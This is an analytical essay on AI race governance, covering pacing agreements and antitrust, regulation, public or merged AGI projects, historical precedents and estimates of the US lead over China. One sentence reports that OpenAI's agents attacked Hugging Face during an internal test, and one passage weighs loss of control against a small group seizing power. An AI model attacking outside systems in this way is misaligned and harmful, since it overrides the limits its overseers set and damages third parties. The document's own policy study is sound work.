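| Newcomers | Free to catch up until they reach the frontier | Face the same costs from the start |
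| When the limit ends | When models pass tests set in advance | When the members decide |
| Who sees the evaluators' findings | The government and, where safe, the public | Mainly the members |

The second row matters because car companies have made agreements that slowed the development of cleaner cars. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four big American carmakers of having agreed for years not to compete in developing pollution controls. They settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean exhaust fumes better than the law required. Both alleged agreements held back technology that would have protected people outside the market, whereas a pacing agreement should hold back only technology that endangers them.

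Profit margins would be a better test of collusion than prices. If the labs did less capability research, they could use some of the spare chips to serve customers, which should make existing models cheaper. But the price of a given level of ability has been falling very fast, partly because newer models do the same work with less computing power. If progress slowed, prices might fall more slowly even without collusion. The labs' costs would also fall more slowly, so an agreement that only slowed research would leave margins roughly unchanged, while a cartel would widen them. Regulators could check this if the labs had to show them their accounts.

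Companies can also capture the process that decides what is safe. In the early 1980s, American makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring faced competition from plastic ones. An association was about to vote on allowing plastic pipes in its model safety code, which many local governments adopted as law. The steel companies claimed that burning plastic gave off toxic fumes. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, and it failed by four votes. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the antitrust laws could apply to the companies, even though they had followed the association's rules.

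The six signatories of the Accord could face a similar suspicion, since they will be setting safety standards for an industry in which they compete. Gan cites a law firm's warning that their regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Amodei named METR as a possible evaluator, but The American Conservative doubts that it is independent enough, because the co-founder of one of its funders now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. These ties are a good reason not to let labs choose their own evaluators, though they aren't evidence of bias in METR's reports.

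Embedded evaluators would also need rules about what they can share. Cartels often collapse because members cheat in secret, so evaluators who reported each lab's plans to the others would expose the cheating and help a cartel last. Evaluators can enforce a safety limit without helping a cartel if they send confidential details to the government and tell rivals only whether each lab has complied.

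## Would governments do better than markets?

Most remedies for the race between labs need a law, but governments may pass a bad law or fail to enforce a good one. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticised the "nirvana approach", in which people compare real markets with an ideal government. A fair comparison is between real labs and real governments, which have elections to win and foreign rivals of their own.

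Unlike markets, governments can bind every lab in a country at once, and they answer to people who have never bought an AI product but would suffer in a catastrophe. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a February 2026 Pew survey in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. But public worry doesn't reliably become policy. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* points out that Washington and Beijing both turned down Amodei's call for pacing. Intervention can also waste resources or do more harm than the problem it was meant to solve, which economists call *government failure*.

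### Binding rules for private labs

The main argument for safety rules is that a lab doesn't fall behind its domestic rivals by taking a precaution that the law requires of them all. The FAA's minimum standards for airlines are an encouraging precedent.

The cost of regulation depends on the rule. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* considers proposals that would require large developers to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could attack critical infrastructure or help someone make biological weapons, and tell the government if a test went badly. The post argues that this would cost very little compared with training a model. That seems right, but these rules, like audits, wouldn't slow the race. A speed limit could slow it but would cost much more.

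Rules fail mainly because regulators don't know what to require. Much of their knowledge comes from the labs, and a test that made sense for last year's models may miss what this year's can do. Rules can also be revoked. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies training large models to share their safety test results with the government. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes this order as the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI at the time. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A law passed by Congress would be harder to undo.

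National rules also apply only within a country's borders. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, governments may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow their own developers if they think other countries aren't doing the same.

### A public developer that goes slowly

A government could instead run its own competing lab and tell it to put safety before speed. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a cautious public lab can make private rivals safer, even though adding a competitor normally makes them less safe. The Harris School of Public Policy explains that if one developer convincingly commits to moving slowly and spending more on safety, the others should slow down too in response.

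This doesn't always work. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues say only that cautious public entry can improve welfare "in some environments". The mechanism suggests two conditions. Rivals have to believe that the public lab will stay cautious, and the lab has to be good enough to matter. Here is a made-up example with private labs that would each run a 40% risk of catastrophe if they won:

| | Public lab's chance of winning | Risk if a private lab wins | Risk if the public lab wins | Total risk |
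| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No public lab | None | 40% | – | 40% |
| Cautious and competitive | 20% | 35% | 10% | 30% |
| Cautious but far behind | 2% | 40% | 10% | 39% |
| Competitive but no longer cautious | 33% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last row describes the main danger. A minister who has spent billions on a lab will want it to produce something before the next election, and generals may want it to beat a foreign rival. If the lab gives in to that pressure, the government has only added another competitor to the AI race.

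The Harris School mentions Switzerland as a country trying something similar. Swiss public institutions released an open language model called Apertus in 2025. It is far less capable than the leading American models, so it probably has little effect on how fast OpenAI or Google develops AI. A public lab like this could still be useful, since its staff would learn enough about AI to inspect private labs.

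### One project instead of several

The most drastic option is to merge frontier research into one project. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take over so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, though lawyers dispute whether the Act allows this. If it does, the government might not have to buy the labs.

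The main argument for a merger is that it ends the race inside the country. *Should there be just one western AGI project* adds that a single project may be easier to protect from spies. The project's director could also pause for six months without worrying about a domestic competitor, as Bostrom's plan for a pause before full release would require.

The race with other countries might get worse. The same analysis finds the effect on the race with China unclear, because a single American project could slow down or could pool everyone's chips and speed up. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) warns that other states may see a national project as a threat to their security and respond by racing or threatening conflict. The paper discusses an alternative, a partnership between companies and a group of US-led allies. This would reassure the allies but still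 leave China out.

An international project that included China would deal with that fear directly. But the two governments would have to share technology that each regards as vital to its defence, and they would still have to monitor everyone else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, though few of them could afford to train a frontier model today.

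### Who controls the single project?

A merger would also put the most capable AI under one chain of command. Rulers have always depended on other people's cooperation, and soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on a crowd. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group could hold power with much less support. If there were several separate labs, anyone who tried this would at least face opponents with similar AI.

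Suppose, using invented numbers, that a merger cut the chance of losing control of AI from 20% to 12% but raised the chance that a small group would seize permanent power from 2% to 10%. The combined risk is 22% either way. Someone who thinks extinction is much worse than dictatorship would favour the merger, but they might change their mind if it cut the chance of losing control by only two percentage points.

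Leaving AI to private labs doesn't remove this danger. A company with a large enough lead would have similar power, and voters couldn't remove its chief executive. A single project would need outside checks no matter who ran it. For example, courts or legislators could inspect a record of every instruction given to the AI. The checks would have to be in place early, while the project's leaders still needed other people's cooperation.

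*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving AGI to one or more companies that work under government rules and sell shares to investors around the world. People in other countries would then gain from the companies' success and have less reason to fear it. A reader of the online version objected that this could make founders and early investors enormously rich and powerful, even though they had helped create the danger. Selling shares widely also spreads income more than it spreads control, since small shareholders rarely decide what a company does.

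### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme to make them. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. The Soviet government took these risks without any pressure from investors or customers.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) note that pathogens escaped from Soviet weapons laboratories several times. In 1979 anthrax spores from a military plant drifted over part of the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

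A private company that did this would have faced lawsuits and perhaps bankruptcy. The Soviet state owned the laboratory, controlled the newspapers and decided which cases the courts could hear, so nobody could force it to pay damages or stop.

The programme was also a race against the United States, which had ended its own offensive programme in 1969. Many Soviet officials didn't believe it had ended, and the treaty had no inspections that could have convinced them. Fudenberg and Koh's models predict this kind of waste when neither side can see that the other has stopped.

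An accident on that scale would be harder to hide in a democracy. But a military AI project would probably be secret even there, so its mistakes would be harder to discover than those of a company that sells to the public.

### American nuclear power

American regulators may have made the opposite mistake with nuclear power. They issued no permits to build new power reactors between 1979 and 2011. In 2012 they approved two reactors in Georgia, which opened about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion.

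Excessive caution can kill people as well. The research website Our World in Data estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power causes about 0.03, including the deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. A large reactor produces roughly eight terawatt-hours a year, so by these figures each reactor that replaces coal saves about 200 lives a year, though fewer where coal plants have good filters.

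Regulators have a reason to be too careful. Everyone will know whom to blame if they approve a reactor and it melts down, but if they delay it for ten years, nobody can identify the people killed by smoke from the coal plant that ran in its place. An AI regulator would be in the same position if it held back a system that could have found a cure.

Nuclear power is a plausible example of excessive caution, but regulation was only one reason that reactor construction stopped. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly than utilities had expected, borrowing was expensive in the early 1980s, and gas later became cheap.

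The US government was much less careful with its own weapons, and set off more than 200 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere or under water. Governments may also be less careful with their own military AI. The European Union's AI Act already exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it covers an AI that screens job applicants but not one that picks military targets.

### Firms that influence their regulators

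Regulators can also end up serving the companies they supervise, which economists call *capture*. Critics of Amodei's proposals mostly worry that large labs will get rules that keep out small labs, but a powerful industry may prefer no rules at all.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology companies have used the fear of China to influence the American government. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting work on facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told the president in a newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". Some of these executives may well believe what they say, but Transformer points out that others want government contracts or looser regulation.

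A public developer or single project would make capture worse in one respect, because the government would be supervising itself. The US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and keep it safe. Congress split the agency in the 1970s, partly because critics thought its promotion of nuclear power was interfering with its safety work.

### Why governments race too

States race because losing can threaten their security, and no world government can hold them to a common rule. Stafford and colleagues cite President Eisenhower, who gave commanders in Europe advance authority to use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion, although he knew this made an accidental war more likely.

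Their draft paper models two states that compete to deploy a powerful technology. Each learns more about it over time, so waiting makes it safer. A state gets 0 if it wins, −1 if either side causes a disaster, and −*e* if it loses, where *e* is enmity, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

A simplified version shows when the state that is behind will take a gamble. Suppose it will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it wins with probability *w* and causes a disaster with probability *d*, and otherwise it loses anyway. Deploying is better when:

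*e* × (*w* + *d*) > *d*

With a 10% risk of disaster, the laggard gambles if enmity is above these levels:

| Laggard's chance of winning by gambling | Enmity needed |
| --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.83 |
| 10% | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.25 |

So a lagging state is dangerous when it hates losing and is close enough to have a real chance of winning. At an enmity of 0.6, a state with a 2% chance of winning would wait, while one with a 10% chance would gamble. Stafford and colleagues think Russia might cut corners to beat the United States to a new weapon, but that Britain would be unlikely to.

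In the full model, a hostile laggard can become more careful once it catches up, because it then knows how to get the same performance more safely. But if enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the race becomes more dangerous as the gap closes. The leader may also rush to finish before a reckless laggard causes a disaster.

Safety research can backfire too. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always use their most powerful version of the technology if its risk of disaster is below about 17%. Above about 20%, they can both hold it back. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely. Reducing enmity never makes things worse in the model.

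### Would China overtake a slower United States?

The most common objection to American regulation is that China wouldn't slow down. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, who said the US was six to nine months ahead and so "every month counts". Amodei accepts part of this argument and says democracies can't slow down by more than their lead.

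In December 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk published an analysis of what would happen to Chinese AI if the US slowed down. It estimates that China is six or seven months behind, and that it would be 13 or 14 months behind without American models to follow. Chinese labs train their models on the output of American ones, a practice called *distillation*. They also buy training data after its price has fallen, and learn from ideas that American labs have already tested. If American labs slow down, Chinese labs have less to copy, so they slow down too.

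American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese labs, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese labs seem to close about half of that gap through distillation. These figures come mainly from an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

We can use these numbers for a rough calculation of what a limit on American computing power would cost. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months:

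| US computing power compared with China's | Lead from computing power alone | Lead if copying still saves China 6.5 months | Lead if copying still wins back half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 times | 9.8 months | 3.3 months | 4.9 months |
| 4 times | 6.5 months | None | 3.3 months |

So American labs could give up half their computing power and probably stay ahead, which fits ChinaTalk's conclusion that such limits would shrink the lead substantially but not eliminate it. ChinaTalk is more optimistic about requiring labs to hold finished models back for testing. If American labs released everything six months later, Chinese labs would also have to wait six months longer to copy it. But the delay wouldn't slow research inside the labs, and models can do harm before they are released, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during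 an internal test.

There are good reasons to treat these estimates with caution:

- Evidence on distillation is scarce. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports a similar estimate, that the gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation, but researchers are all working from limited data.
- Epoch AI dates models by their public release. American labs often keep their best models private for months, so ChinaTalk's author thinks the true lead may be about two months longer.
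- American labs are already trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that it has cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. If that lasts, the American lead should grow, but delaying releases would then do less to slow China.
- China seems to be closest in software engineering, because a customer can see the code and actions an American model produces even when its reasoning is hidden. That is also the ability that matters most for hacking and for automating AI research.

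Chinese labs also depend on American chips. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for many overseas data centres that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's supply and a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the Chinese lab Moonshot could go from a major release every six months to less than one a year if it lost all its overseas computing power.

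The rule will work only if the Commerce Department enforces it, and critics accuse the department's head of stalling an earlier crackdown on chip smuggling. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* adds that the largest Chinese companies have stockpiles and that middlemen may find chips in other countries.

A short slowdown is much safer for the American lead than a long one. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a scenario in which a country six months behind would need 12 months, in the AI Futures Project's judgment, to catch a leader that had stopped completely. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, so a lead that depends on chips could shrink quickly once China made enough of its own.

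Gan also finds that a badly designed American limit could raise risk worldwide. A cap on monthly risk makes the American project safer but delays it mostly near the end, when AI is very capable and a racing China could catch up. A rule that spread the delay more evenly would reduce this problem.

Supporters of the objection rarely say how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington and getting no clear answer from anyone. If every month counts when the lead is six months, every month could count just as much when the lead is 12. Some proposals for extending the lead, such as using AI to speed up AI research, would also increase the danger that a slowdown is supposed to reduce.

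An agreement with China would make a longer slowdown possible, but each side would have to check that the other was complying. In Gan's example, both countries keep adding computers during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a cheater could pull ahead. The agreement stops being worth keeping after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 32 months, while doubling it means the agreement never works. The AI Futures Project's own plan is for a five-year pause.
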